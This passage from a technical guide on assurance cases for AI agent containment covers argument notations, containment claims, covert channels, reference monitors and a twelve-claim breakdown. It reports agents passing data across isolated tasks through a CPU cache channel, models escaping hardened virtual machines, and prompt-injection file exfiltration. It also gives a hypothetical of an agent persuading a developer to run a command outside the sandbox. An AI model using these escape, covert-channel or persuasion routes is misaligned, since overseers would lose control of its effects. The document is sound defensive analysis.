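    - Side-claim B: The proxy's settings do not change after the configuration check.
    - Claim 2: The proxy's settings allow the listed hosts and refuse all others.
      - Evidence: Configuration check report
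    - Claim 3: The proxy refused every request to an unlisted host in the test.
      - Evidence: Refusal test log

Side-claim A is the weakest part of the argument, and the GSN version relies on it without stating it. Stating it lets a reviewer look for exceptions. For example, if every test request gave the host by name, the log provides no direct evidence about requests that give a numeric address.

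The two versions are similar enough for software to store both in one format. The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software standards, publishes the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) for this purpose. SACM represents a case as claims, references to evidence and the asserted links between them. In SCSC's translation from GSN, an assumption becomes a claim labelled "assumed". A harness supplier could then use software to produce its register of assumptions from the case.

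Unlike the basic notations, SACM allows one claim to challenge another and a case to record in detail where its evidence came from. SACM is mainly a format for tools. Version 2.0 had no visual notation of its own, so Selviandro (2021) developed one in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*. Version 2.3 includes a visual notation.

### What a well-formed diagram leaves open

Both versions of the proxy argument follow the rules of their notation, but both could still be wrong. In GSN, an author who draws G2 and G3 beneath G1 asserts that they are sufficient for G1. The rules only govern which elements may connect and how authors should word them, so a correctly connected goal can be false. SCSC warns that using GSN to present an argument "does not establish the truth of that argument".

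Software can catch some mistakes in reasoning if someone first translates the argument into formal logic, but it cannot check whether the premises are true. Rushby illustrates this with variations on a textbook syllogism. A program can detect that "Socrates is dead" does not follow from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", but it will accept that Spiderman is mortal if one of the premises is that Spiderman is a man. Similarly, a program could confirm that Claim 1 follows from the two claims and two side-claims beneath it, but not that side-claim A is true of this proxy.

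The evidence has a similar problem, since a GSN solution is only a reference, not a claim. The file behind "Refusal test log" might record a test of last year's proxy, or one in which some requests got through. Even an accurate label can mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a case that cites a system having "passed N tests", and point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. They replace the phrase with a claim of N successive successes and no other failures. G3 is similarly safer than "the proxy passed its refusal test", because a single forwarded request in the log would make G3 false.

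### Whether every step should be deductive

A step is deductive if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are, and inductive if the premises only make the conclusion likely. The GSN version of the proxy argument is inductive, because G2 and G3 could both be true even if the proxy forwards some untested kind of request. In CAE, the side-claims make the same step deductive. Engineers disagree about whether every step should be deductive.

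Rushby thinks every step from claims to claims should be deductive, because any inductive step worth considering must be missing a premise that would make it deductive. If the author knows the premise, they should add it. If not, nobody can say how large the gap is, and adding more reassuring claims will not show that it has closed. He keeps steps from evidence to claims inductive, because a test log or an inspection can never guarantee a general claim about the world. He thinks reviewers should weigh the evidence and, once it passes some threshold, treat the claim it supports as settled.

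His other reasons are practical. Reviewers of a deductive step know exactly what to check, which is whether the sub-claims could all be true and the claim false. They can also check such steps one at a time, whereas a gap in an inductive step might depend on something elsewhere in the case. And when an author declares a list of conditions complete, critics know to look for a missing one.

Rushby considers several objections to deductive steps. One is that they are hard to write, but he replies that this may reflect how hard the problem is. A more philosophical objection is that no list of conditions is ever complete. For example, a metal bar expands in proportion to its temperature unless something encases it, someone is hammering one end, or any of countless other exceptions applies. Rushby accepts that some unknown condition may always remain, but sees no practical gain in calling every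 step inductive because of it. Another objection is that premises strong enough to guarantee a claim may have weaker evidence behind them. If engineers cannot find a better argument in that case, he says, they should change the system.

Graydon makes a more damaging objection in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. Many safety cases argue that engineers looked for hazards adequately and dealt with all those they found, so all hazards are under control. An author could make this argument deductive by changing the first premise to "engineers have identified all hazards". But the author has no better grounds for believing the new premise, so the change "would merely relocate the unavoidable induction". Side-claim A does the same for the proxy, moving the doubt about untested requests from the step into the side-claim without reducing it.

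Rushby and Graydon agree that some induction is unavoidable, so they disagree only about whether moving it is worth the effort. It probably is for containment, because a single exception would make the top claim false, and a sentence that identifies exactly where exceptions could occur is useful to a tester. Moving the doubt does not reduce it, although an author who has made every step deductive may be tempted to think it does.

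Rushby's claim that nobody can measure the gap in an inductive step also seems too strong. A company might know that one in ten of its reviewed arguments later turned out to have a flaw. That would give it a rough idea of the risk in the next argument, even if it didn't know where the flaw might be.

Later proposals are less strict. Bloomfield and Rushby want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". During development, an author can attach an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here" to keep the gap visible. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) goes further and accepts an inductive step if it crosses a set threshold of probability or credibility. This makes cases easier to write, but it requires someone to estimate the doubt, which Rushby believes nobody can do.

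Deductive steps do not require mathematical symbols, and the CAE version of the proxy argument is in ordinary English. Graydon separately objects that formal logic shuts out managers, operators and others who need to read the case. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed making assurance arguments more formal. Few claimed a specific benefit, and none gave substantial evidence for one.

### Whether notation helps readers

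Kelly reports that companies using GSN found that it made safety arguments easier to understand, improved discussion and shortened the time to reach agreement. Projects using it at the time included the Eurofighter and London Underground's Jubilee Line extension. However, he gives no measurements, and he helped create the notation.

Practitioners are mostly positive about the notations too. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used a structured notation such as GSN. Many said it helped them organise their material, but four had negative views. One complained that the notations add "all kinds of stuff" to what should be premises and reasoning. Most of the 19 had also written cases as prose.

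The controlled evidence is weaker. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues asked people to evaluate and communicate the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. Toulmin's scheme helped with one article but not the other. Participants found the structures hard to produce, and their results from the same text varied greatly. Two engineers could therefore read the same proxy documentation and draw quite different diagrams. However, the experiment tested neither GSN nor CAE, and reading a finished diagram is easier than making one.

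Studies of security risk models, which show how attacks could happen, have had mixed results for diagrams in general. *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* (Volden-Freberg and Erdogan, 2019) compared graphical and textual notes on the same type of diagram. People understood both equally well, but those with the graphical notes spent 23% less time on each task. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* reports an experiment with 61 professionals in which tables were easier to understand than diagrams. Text labels made the diagrams clearer than icons did.

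None of these experiments measured whether readers find more flaws in an assurance case when it is drawn as a diagram. Rushby thinks diagrams help people find their way around a case but doubts they help much in judging it, which requires reading the detailed text behind each step. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) tested whether the choice of notation changes the structure of the argument people write.

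A harness supplier can reasonably choose whichever notation its reviewers already know. Requiring a side-claim for every step would probably matter more than the choice of notation, and a supplier can do that in GSN, CAE or a plain table.

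## Stating what "contained" means

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives sample claims for developers to adapt, such as "System X cannot connect to external databases or internet endpoints." Nobody could test this claim as written, because it omits which settings block the connection and when they apply. It would also be false for the coding agent, which has to download packages.

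A top claim for the coding agent could read:

> While the agent runs in configuration C, no effect outside the permitted set E occurs, whatever actions the model emits.

The author still has to define C and E, and to decide what counts as an effect and when the agent is running.

### The terms of the claim

Configuration C covers the harness and its version, the sandbox settings, the tools, the proxy's list of hosts, and the folders and passwords the agent can reach. Without C, the claim is about a product that customers can run with or without a sandbox. C should consist of facts that someone can check on the machine. "The sandbox is running" is better than "the sandbox setting is on", since Claude Code can run commands unsandboxed even with the setting on. An author can also put too much into C, for example by including "the sandbox has no flaws". The claim then becomes almost true by definition,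 and a reviewer may mistake the premise that is hardest to prove for a description of the setup. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) usefully proposes checking whether a reviewer can trace a conclusion to the experiment behind it and see exactly how far the conclusion applies.

The permitted set E lists what the agent may do: read and write files in the repository, run processes inside the sandbox, and fetch packages through the proxy. Reading belongs on the list because a secret the agent has read can end up in a commit. Without E, the claim would be "no effect occurs", which is false of any useful agent. "No harmful effect occurs" is too vague, since two reviewers can disagree about what is harmful. A list of forbidden effects would be precise but would permit anything its author failed to think of.

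The words "no effect" cover every route by which the agent could cause one, so the case has to establish effect exclusivity, meaning that no route bypasses the checked interface. Developers can easily miss a route. The cryptographer Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that in September 2026 OpenAI paused further training runs of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside service. The false premise was that looking up internet names did not count as a connection to the outside.

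"While the agent runs" needs a definite start and end. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that disproved a premise about the start, that nothing in a project folder takes effect before the user agrees to trust the folder. The end is also easy to get wrong, because a process the agent started may outlive the task, and a file it wrote may do nothing until another program opens it a week later. For the coding agent, the period could begin when the harness first reads the project folder and end when all the agent's processes have stopped and someone has accepted or discarded its changes.

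The last phrase, "whatever actions the model emits", separates containment from good behaviour. Without it, the claim could be true because the model never tried anything else. A thousand clean runs would be fairly good evidence for that weaker claim, but only for the model that produced them and for similar tasks.

### What a boundary can enforce

Such a claim can cover only some of the properties a developer wants. Moon and Varshney call a property boundary-enforceable if it is a statement about actions, their arguments, events at the boundary and the state of the system. They write it as a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), where *s* is the state before the action, *a* is the action with its arguments, *e* is the resulting event and *s*′ is the state afterwards. When the coding agent asks for a package, *a* is the request and *e* is the proxy's response. The condition might require *e*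 to be either a download from a listed host or a refusal, which counts as an event with no effect. The agent may therefore ask for anything without making the claim false. Including the state allows rules that depend on history, such as a cap on the number of steps.

Truthfulness is not boundary-enforceable. Suppose the agent writes "this change is safe to release" in a file in the repository. The action, the event and the type of file are the same whether the sentence is true or false. A harness could check a narrower sentence, such as "all tests passed", against the test log, but only because someone has turned that one statement into a checkable fact. Persuasion is even harder to check because it also depends on the reader. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) similarly distinguishes structural integrity, which an ordinary program can verify with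 certainty, from semantic safety, which it cannot.

Developers can bring a judgement about content inside the boundary by recording it as a fact. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a travel agent that may commit at most 2,000 euros and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can decide whether a hotel suits a family, so the parties agree on a specific model and prompt to produce the rating, and they treat the recorded rating as the truth. The system can enforce a recorded rating of at least 7, but the hotel may still be bad. Similarly, a harness can block every commit that a reviewing model has not passed. Its supplier may then claim that the reviewing model passed every commit, but not that every commit is harmless.

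Moon and Varshney warn that an interface with a general-purpose shell gives a much weaker guarantee than one with a few narrow actions, because a single shell action can run any program. A coding agent needs a shell, so its containment claim has to be about the files and connections that programs can reach, which the operating system and the proxy control, rather than the commands the agent types.

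### The channels a claim leaves out

Computer scientists have tried to state claims like this for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a service program that someone else owns. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing the data on to its owner. Blocking the program's access to other files is not enough, because data can leave through three types of channel:

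- Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and an outsider can read. For the coding agent, one might be a download cache that several projects share.
- Legitimate channels exist for a good reason but can carry extra information. Lampson's example is the bill, since the program could encode data in the amount. The coding agent's package requests are similar, because the registry learns every name that the agent asks for.
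- Covert channels were never intended to carry information. A program can vary how heavily it loads a computer, for instance, and another program on the same computer can measure the changes.

Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, which he called "quite impractical". He also proposed masking, in which the customer decides everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill, and the owner could only accept or reject it. A developer could mask the coding agent's package requests by fixing the list of packages in advance, but then the agent couldn't try a new library. Masking a covert channel might mean slowing the program down or generating fake disk activity. If that is too inefficient, Lampson wrote, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much information the channel carries.

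All of these remedies except total isolation require a complete list of channels. Lampson doubted that there was "any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own examples were the ones he could think of. An unqualified claim of "no effect" in a containment case is therefore almost certainly too strong.

*Sandlock* (2026), which describes a Linux sandbox for code that agents run, is more careful. It excludes flaws in the kernel (the core of the operating system), side channels, attackers who already have special privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. A reviewer can then ask whether these exclusions matter in a given installation. Side channels may matter little on a laptop that runs nobody else's programs, but they matter more on a shared server. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model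 training environment* reported that agents testing the company's defences had communicated across isolated tasks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* explains that the agents were asked to do this and ran in separate virtual machines with no permitted network or file link. It was false to assume that separate virtual machines on the same hardware could not exchange information.

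Limiting a channel's capacity may also protect less than it seems to. A covert channel that carries one bit an hour would need almost eleven days to send a 256-bit secret key, which is longer than most tasks last. But it could send the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company's product has a serious unfixed flaw, in an hour. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that capable agents would choose to send the most damaging fact. The sender and receiver may not need to agree on the question beforehand, since both can use the same general knowledge to work out which fact matters most.

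Schroeder de Witt concludes that a limit on leakage limits harm only if the sender does not act strategically, the two sides lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small even for that fact. A claim that allows for any action the model might take cannot rely on the first condition. The second would be hard to defend if both sides are copies of the same model. That leaves the third, which for a one-bit secret means closing the channel almost completely. The argument is theoretical and does not show how often agents would leak strategically, but a claim about every possible action has to allow for it.

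### Data that left through an approved domain

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, may connect only to approved domains. One of them is Anthropic's own, because the product cannot work without it. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that a user's files could reach an outsider through that domain. This disproved the premise that data sent to Anthropic's service would stay under the user's control. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that PromptArmor documented the problem two days after Cowork's preview launched, and Willison (2026) drew attention to it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. The Decoder adds that the underlying flaw was known before Cowork existed, so a review of known problems might have caught it before the launch.

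"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic wrote. Whether Cowork was "contained" depends on the definition of E. If E permits any connection to an approved domain, nothing outside E happened and the top claim was true, even though a user could lose files. If E permits only the requests Cowork needs to serve its own user, the claim was false. The first definition is more dangerous in an assurance case because every test would pass. Moon and Varshney call this type of mistake a property-completeness gap: the rule the system enforces doesn't capture the policy its designers intended.

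Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function the agent can reach through that domain. Anthropic's fix kept the domain on the list but limited what Cowork could do there.

For the coding agent, an entry for a package registry may also grant the ability to publish packages, if the registry accepts uploads from anyone with an account. E should therefore permit "downloading package files from this registry", not "connecting to this registry", and the proxy has to enforce the difference, which it cannot do by checking only hostnames. The supplier also needs to review the list periodically, since the registry's owner can add a function at any time. Even a narrow entry lets some information out, because the registry still receives the names of the packages the agent requests. *LACUNA* (2026) notes this limit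 in one family of access rules, which can restrict an agent to listed resources but cannot control the flow of information inside a permitted operation.

### A harmful commit, a persuasive reply and a shared folder

The build server automatically runs the coding agent's commits with production passwords, but the agent itself only wrote to its repository, which E permits. A claim that covers only that write is true but of little use to the company, and nobody could ever support a claim that covers every later consequence, because people may run the code for years. The claim could reasonably cover consequences up to the first point at which a person, or a system with its own assurance case, decides whether to use the agent's work. The automatic build would then count as the agent's effect, but a release that a developer had reviewed would not.

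Any definition of E permits some harm. Developers can narrow E to stop the agent from deleting its repository, and Cowork has a setting that lets the agent write to a folder but not delete from it. The agent could presumably still fill a file with nonsense. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their contracts, writing that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing".

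A persuasive message is harder to deal with. The agent might end its task by telling the developer, "The tests will pass only if you run this command outside the sandbox." If the developer runs it, the agent has caused an effect outside E without taking a forbidden action. A boundary cannot control what a reader decides, so the claim has to exclude effects that people cause after reading the agent's output. The harness could reduce this risk by showing developers only the changed code and the test results, much as Lampson suggested restricting the form of the bill, but developers would lose the agent's explanations, which they often need to review its work.

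This exclusion should not cover people who help enforce the boundary, such as a user who can approve a retry outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork avoided the problem because no component could grant an exception. Configuration C should turn off such retries for the coding agent.

Shared storage can let two runs of an agent leak a secret together, even if each run is contained on its own. Suppose one run can read the secret but has no network access, while a later run has network access but cannot read the secret directly. If the first run can write to a folder that the second can read, the first can copy the secret there and the second can send it out.

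In 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations assuming that separate runs could not communicate, but they could all write to a shared internal package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models communicated through unauthorised channels. An internal team noticed messages in late May, according to Green, but the company did not act until July. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, concludes that runs that are limited individually can develop a shared memory, which an analysis of any single run will miss.

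Lampson required a confined program to be "memoryless", keeping nothing from one call to the next. ElBendary's design resets an agent's state between runs and keeps only what a separate check has verified. A coding agent cannot follow this rule completely, because its job is to leave changes in a repository that later runs will read. Anthropic also reports that agents are carrying more and more material between sessions. The claim should therefore treat all runs that share any writable storage as one agent, and E should limit what they can do together.

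### Every possible action or a limited model

*A Structured Approach* separates control-based claims, which depend on design choices such as disabling the network, from intrinsic claims, which depend on the model being unable or unwilling to do something. The top claim here is control-based. Supporting that claim for every possible action usually means restricting the agent's access, which makes the agent less useful.

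Anthropic's products show how serious the drawbacks of this can be. Its chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The agent can do little damage there, but it has no lasting workspace and cannot reach the user's files. Cowork can work on those files from inside a virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran in the virtual machine, and any failure at startup made the product unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved out local tool servers, partly because some had to work with other programs on the user's computer. An all-actions claim about the virtual machine no longer covers those servers.

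Ciliberto and colleagues try to reduce this loss of usefulness. In their system, the agent may take any action if it supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the contract. The guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious, as long as the agent is isolated, the checking software works and the formal descriptions of the tools are accurate. But someone has to write the contract in a formal language, and the agent has to find a proof for every tool call.

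A claim that relies on the model's limits lets the agent keep the open internet and a wide choice of tools. But the developer has to retest each new model, and the tests may miss an attack that would succeed. Single attempts at prompt injection almost never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, an employee unknowingly gave Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out secret credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The false premise was that users want whatever they type. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic could have prevented the leak in that situation.

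The two types of claim overlap. If a case leaves out kernel flaws, the words "whatever actions the model emits" are true only if the kernel has no usable flaw or the model cannot find and use one. OpenAI's strongest models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines while testing the company's new defences in 2026, so a supplier cannot assume that a model lacks this skill. A supplier could claim that the sandbox and proxy block every forbidden action as long as the kernel works correctly, and claim separately that a named model could not break the kernel in tests of a stated length. When the customer switches to a new model, the supplier would have to repeat those tests but could keep the rest of the argument.

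## Breaking the containment claim into parts

The top claim covers every effect the coding agent could cause, and no single test or proof can support all of it. The author has to divide it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. The reference monitor, a 1972 idea from computer security, is a good starting point.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, although some of them could write and run any program they liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. Most existing defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access. A coding agent is in much the same position as that user, because it has legitimate access and can write and run programs.

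A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson gives three requirements for the mechanism that makes the checks:

- The system always invokes it, so no access can bypass it.
- No program can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Designers can seem to meet all three if they are vague about what counts as the monitor. GCOS III, an operating system of the time, ran on hardware that kept each program inside its own area of memory. But the hardware's check was off while the operating system did work on a program's behalf, such as reading from a disk, so programs could bypass it. If the operating system counts as the checker at those times, the monitor contains 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The coding agent's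 supplier has a similar problem if the file tools run outside the sandbox. Either the sandbox doesn't check every access, or the harness is part of the monitor and someone has to verify all of it.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call the first requirement complete mediation. It applies during startup, crash recovery and shutdown as well as normal use. They also distrust systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since. A harness with an "always allow" button has this problem.

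The principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage when a check fails. It also shortens the assurance case, because if the coding agent cannot reach a production password, the case does not have to address how the agent would use it.

Later designers tried to make the monitor smaller. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed the separation kernel, which makes one computer behave like several separate machines joined by a few known wires. The kernel only keeps the machines apart, and components such as a file server apply any more detailed rules. One working kernel took up about 5,000 words of memory, including its data.

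The U.S. Government (2007) turned this idea into a set of requirements called a protection profile. Developers had to explain how their kernel prevented bypass and tampering, and why each of its modules was simple enough to analyse. If start-up failed, the machine had to halt, which would rule out Claude Code's default of carrying on without a sandbox.

The profile left the rules themselves to whoever built the larger system. Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote the profile, concede in *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited* that doubt about those rules may weaken the assurance argument. Their partial remedy is two levels of rules. Coarse rules state which groups of programs may exchange information, and fine rules state which program may use which file or device. In the strictest version, an exchange needs permission at both levels, so a reviewer who reads only the coarse rules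 knows the most that the fine ones could allow. For the coding agent, one coarse rule might be that nothing in the sandbox reaches the network except through the proxy.

US authorities withdrew the profile in 2011, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), though the National Security Agency (NSA) still considered separation kernels a sound design. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* mentions difficulties in maintaining the assurance of evaluated products. A harness that changes every few weeks would face these difficulties much more often.

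### Twelve claims for the coding agent

The author can first divide the top claim by the routes through which the agent could cause an outside effect: files, processes, the network, credentials (passwords and keys), shared services and people. Shared services are those that other runs or programs also use, such as a package cache or the build server. People are a route because someone might grant the agent wider access.

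For each route, the author has to show that nothing bypasses the check, that the agent cannot tamper with it and that it works correctly. Correctness replaces Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small, which he included so that people could establish that it worked. These three requirements would make eighteen claims across all the routes, but some routes can share a check.

Suppose all the agent's tools run inside the sandbox, which controls files and processes. The proxy controls the network and holds the registry password, which it adds to permitted requests. The controller, a small program that belongs to the harness but runs outside the sandbox, handles the agent's interactions with shared services and people. The agent works on its own copy of the repository, and the controller passes on the agent's changes only after a person accepts them.

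Each of the six routes needs its own claim that nothing bypasses the check. The author has to show only once that each of the three checks is tamper-proof and correct, which adds six more claims. These twelve claims are the leaves of the tree, which means that evidence supports them directly:

- Top claim: While the agent runs in configuration C, no effect outside the permitted set E occurs, whatever actions the model emits.
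  - Files: leaves 1, 3 and 4
  - Processes: leaves 2, 3 and 4
  - Network: leaves 5, 7 and 8
  - Credentials: leaves 6, 7 and 8
  - Shared services: leaves 9, 11 and 12
  - People: leaves 10, 11 and 12
  - Side-claim: The agent can cause outside effects only through these six routes.

| Leaf | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Files, no bypass | Every file access by the agent's tools and processes goes through the sandbox's rules | List of tools and where each one runs; trace of file accesses in test runs |
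| 2. Processes, no bypass | Every process the agent starts runs in the sandbox and stops when the task ends | Record of all processes on the machine during and after test tasks |
| 3. Sandbox, no tampering | The agent cannot change the sandbox's rules or software | Permissions on every file that affects them; attempts to change them from inside |
| 4. Sandbox, correct | The sandbox allows only the file accesses and processes in E | Review of the rules; systematic tests; analysis of the kernel code that enforces them |
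| 5. Network, no bypass | Every outgoing connection, including name lookups, goes through the proxy | Recording of all traffic leaving the machine, compared with the proxy's log |
| 6. Credentials, no bypass | Every password and key stays outside the sandbox, where only the proxy can use it | Search of the sandbox's files, memory and settings for dummy passwords planted outside |
| 7. Proxy, no tampering | The agent cannot change the proxy's software, host list or stored passwords | Permissions on the proxy's files; attempts to change them from inside |
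| 8. Proxy, correct | The proxy forwards only the package downloads in E | Code review; proof or thorough testing of the rule for requests |
| 9. Shared services, no bypass | The agent's changes reach shared services only through the controller | List of every program that reads what the agent writes |
| 10. People, no bypass | Every request for wider access goes to the controller, whoever makes it | Settings check; trials with users whose task the sandbox blocks |
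| 11. Controller, no tampering | Nothing the agent writes can change the controller's rules | Review of every input to the controller; attempts to change its rules |
| 12. Controller, correct | The controller refuses wider access and releases only changes that a person has accepted | Code review; tests of every type of request |

Evidence for one kind of leaf gives little support to the others. A flawless proof that the proxy's code is correct would support leaf 8, but it would not show that all traffic reaches the proxy, as leaf 5 requires. The top claim also depends on all twelve leaves, so small doubts about each can add up.

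Reviewers can easily check too little for the tampering leaves. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a user's current permissions don't settle whether the user could ever access a file. Reviewers also have to check whether the user could change those permissions, or change who may change them, and so on. For example, the coding agent might be unable to write to the sandbox's settings but able to edit a script that generates them the next time the sandbox starts.

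Leaf 9 depends on the controller holding changes until someone reviews them. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor that can only allow or refuse an effect has to decide immediately, often without knowing enough about where the request came from or what the agent intends. Holding the effect in a staging area lets the monitor decide later, but it then has to tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the effect had happened.

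Leaves 11 and 12 become much harder to support if the controller consults a second model. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, a model used as a monitor still receives text that the agent controls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a monitor that intercepts system calls (programs' requests to the operating system's kernel) before they take effect. A fixed profile decides some requests, and a language model judges whether the rest are necessary and safe. Nobody can analyse that model completely, so to support an all-actions claim, the case's author would have to assume that the model approves every request the profile leaves to it.

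### Whether the list of routes is complete

If the agent had a seventh route, the top claim could be false even if all twelve leaves were true. The case therefore needs the side-claim that there are only six routes. In Rushby's aviation example, engineers argue that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. Their argument works only if the aircraft has no other mode. For the coding agent, the side-claim and the six bypass leaves together amount to effect exclusivity.

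The side-claim is the hardest part of the tree to support. Each leaf concerns something engineers can find and examine, such as a proxy or a settings file, whereas the side-claim is that no other routes exist. Saltzer and Schroeder describe preventing all unauthorised use as a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because doing so means anticipating every possible threat. Ordinary use rarely reveals a route missing from the list, since users don't look for one. Testers who work from the list will test only the six routes on it. Anderson warned that a system's security is still unknown even if a team of skilled attackers finds no way in.

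Adding "any other route" as a seventh item would make the list complete by definition, but the author would then need evidence for a claim about routes that nobody has identified.

Even the known routes are hard to count. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with built-in checks on agents' tool calls, withdraws an earlier claim that the system checked all 123 paths from agent to system. A new count found 59 paths, 43 of which had a check. Six paths through system calls were still open and left for a later version. The count covers only synchronous paths, in which the system responds directly to the agent's request, so it would presumably miss a file that another program opens a week later.

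It helps to start from an interface that engineers can list completely. On Linux, a process can affect the world outside its own memory almost only through system calls, and the kernel's source code lists them all. The author can assign each call to a route or block it. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that where a system enforces its rules determines which operations are visible and which effects it can block. Monitoring system calls can show that a program sent data to a permitted host, but not what the host then does with the data or what a tool does on another machine.

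Rushby's 1981 paper describes a way to look for routes that nobody listed. He discusses an encryption device in which two components may communicate only through the encryption unit and one narrow, filtered bypass. It is difficult to prove that there is no third channel while the two permitted ones exist. He therefore proposes cutting the permitted channels in a model of the system and proving that the components are then completely isolated, which would show that there was no other channel.

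Testers could try something similar with the coding agent by switching off the proxy, giving the sandbox a disposable copy of the repository and stopping the controller from passing anything on. They would then run the agent and look for effects outside the sandbox. The results would be easy to judge, because any effect would reveal another route. But testers can overlook an effect, and they would miss a route that exists only while the proxy is running.

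The side-claim needs an exception for side channels, such as the shared processor cache that OpenAI's agents used, unless the author adds a claim about who else uses the hardware.

### Dividing by asset or by defensive layer

The author could instead divide the claim by asset, with one branch for the source code, another for customer data and another for the production passwords. Carmakers begin their security analysis with a list of assets, and customers can easily see what such a case protects. But a single gap in the network rules could expose every asset, so the same evidence would have to appear in every branch. The list could also omit something valuable, whereas the top claim rules out all effects outside E, including effects on anything not listed.

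Dividing the claim by defensive layer suits a company where a different team runs each layer. ElBendary describes four layers for agents. The infrastructure layer handles identity and logging, the role layer limits what each agent may decide, the resource layer limits what it can reach, and the semantic layer filters what the model reads and writes. All four could work as designed and still leave some route undefended, and dividing the claim this way would not help anyone notice the gap. Evidence about the semantic layer also concerns the model's disposition rather than containment.

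Dividing the claim by route suits containment best because each branch covers one way the top claim could be false. A list of assets is still useful as a check. For each asset, the author can ask how the agent might reach it and whether that route is already listed. Asking this about the production passwords would remind the author of the build server, which is easy to forget when thinking only about the agent's own machine.

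### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of boundary for each of its three main agent products. The table compares them on four of the six routes.

| Route | claude.ai: remote container | Claude Code: local sandbox with approvals | Cowork: virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Temporary files for one session | Reads allowed, writes only in the workspace | Only folders shared with the virtual machine |
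| Processes | Container on Anthropic's servers | Sandbox built into the user's operating system | Virtual machine with its own kernel |
| Credentials | Files on the user's machine are out of reach | Within reach if stored where the agent can read | Kept outside; the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session |
| People | No approvals from the user | User can approve exceptions | Boundary doesn't depend on the user's judgement |

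In claude.ai, the main danger is that the agent's code could reach another customer's data or Anthropic's own systems, so most of the difficulty lies in shared services (leaf 9).

Claude Code depends most on people, because users can approve exceptions to the sandbox. Leaf 10 is therefore false for Claude Code unless an administrator turns exceptions off. Anthropic chose approvals because most Claude Code users are developers who can read shell commands, and it gave Cowork a virtual machine because office workers usually can't read them.

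Cowork has the strongest protection against tampering, but only two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would survive if the agent took full control of the virtual machine. The other four depend on that kernel. After the file leak through an approved domain in January 2026, Anthropic added a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from others. Leaf 7 is therefore probably weaker for this token rule than for a rule that the host computer enforces.

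Anthropic reports that in all three products, the widely used components held and its own additions failed. The components that held include gVisor, which isolates the containers, and the software that runs the virtual machines. In Cowork, the proxy that Anthropic wrote let data out. This suggests that a supplier should put extra effort into leaves about its own code, such as leaf 8. However, the evidence comes from a few incidents at one company. Anthropic also concentrated its review of claude.ai on the newer parts it had built itself, so it was more likely to find flaws there.

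### How much a second layer adds

Engineers who doubt one boundary often add another, for example by running the sandbox inside a virtual machine. Suppose each layer has a probability *p* of letting a forbidden effect through during a task. If the layers fail independently, both fail with probability *p*². With *p* = 0.01, that is one task in 10,000.

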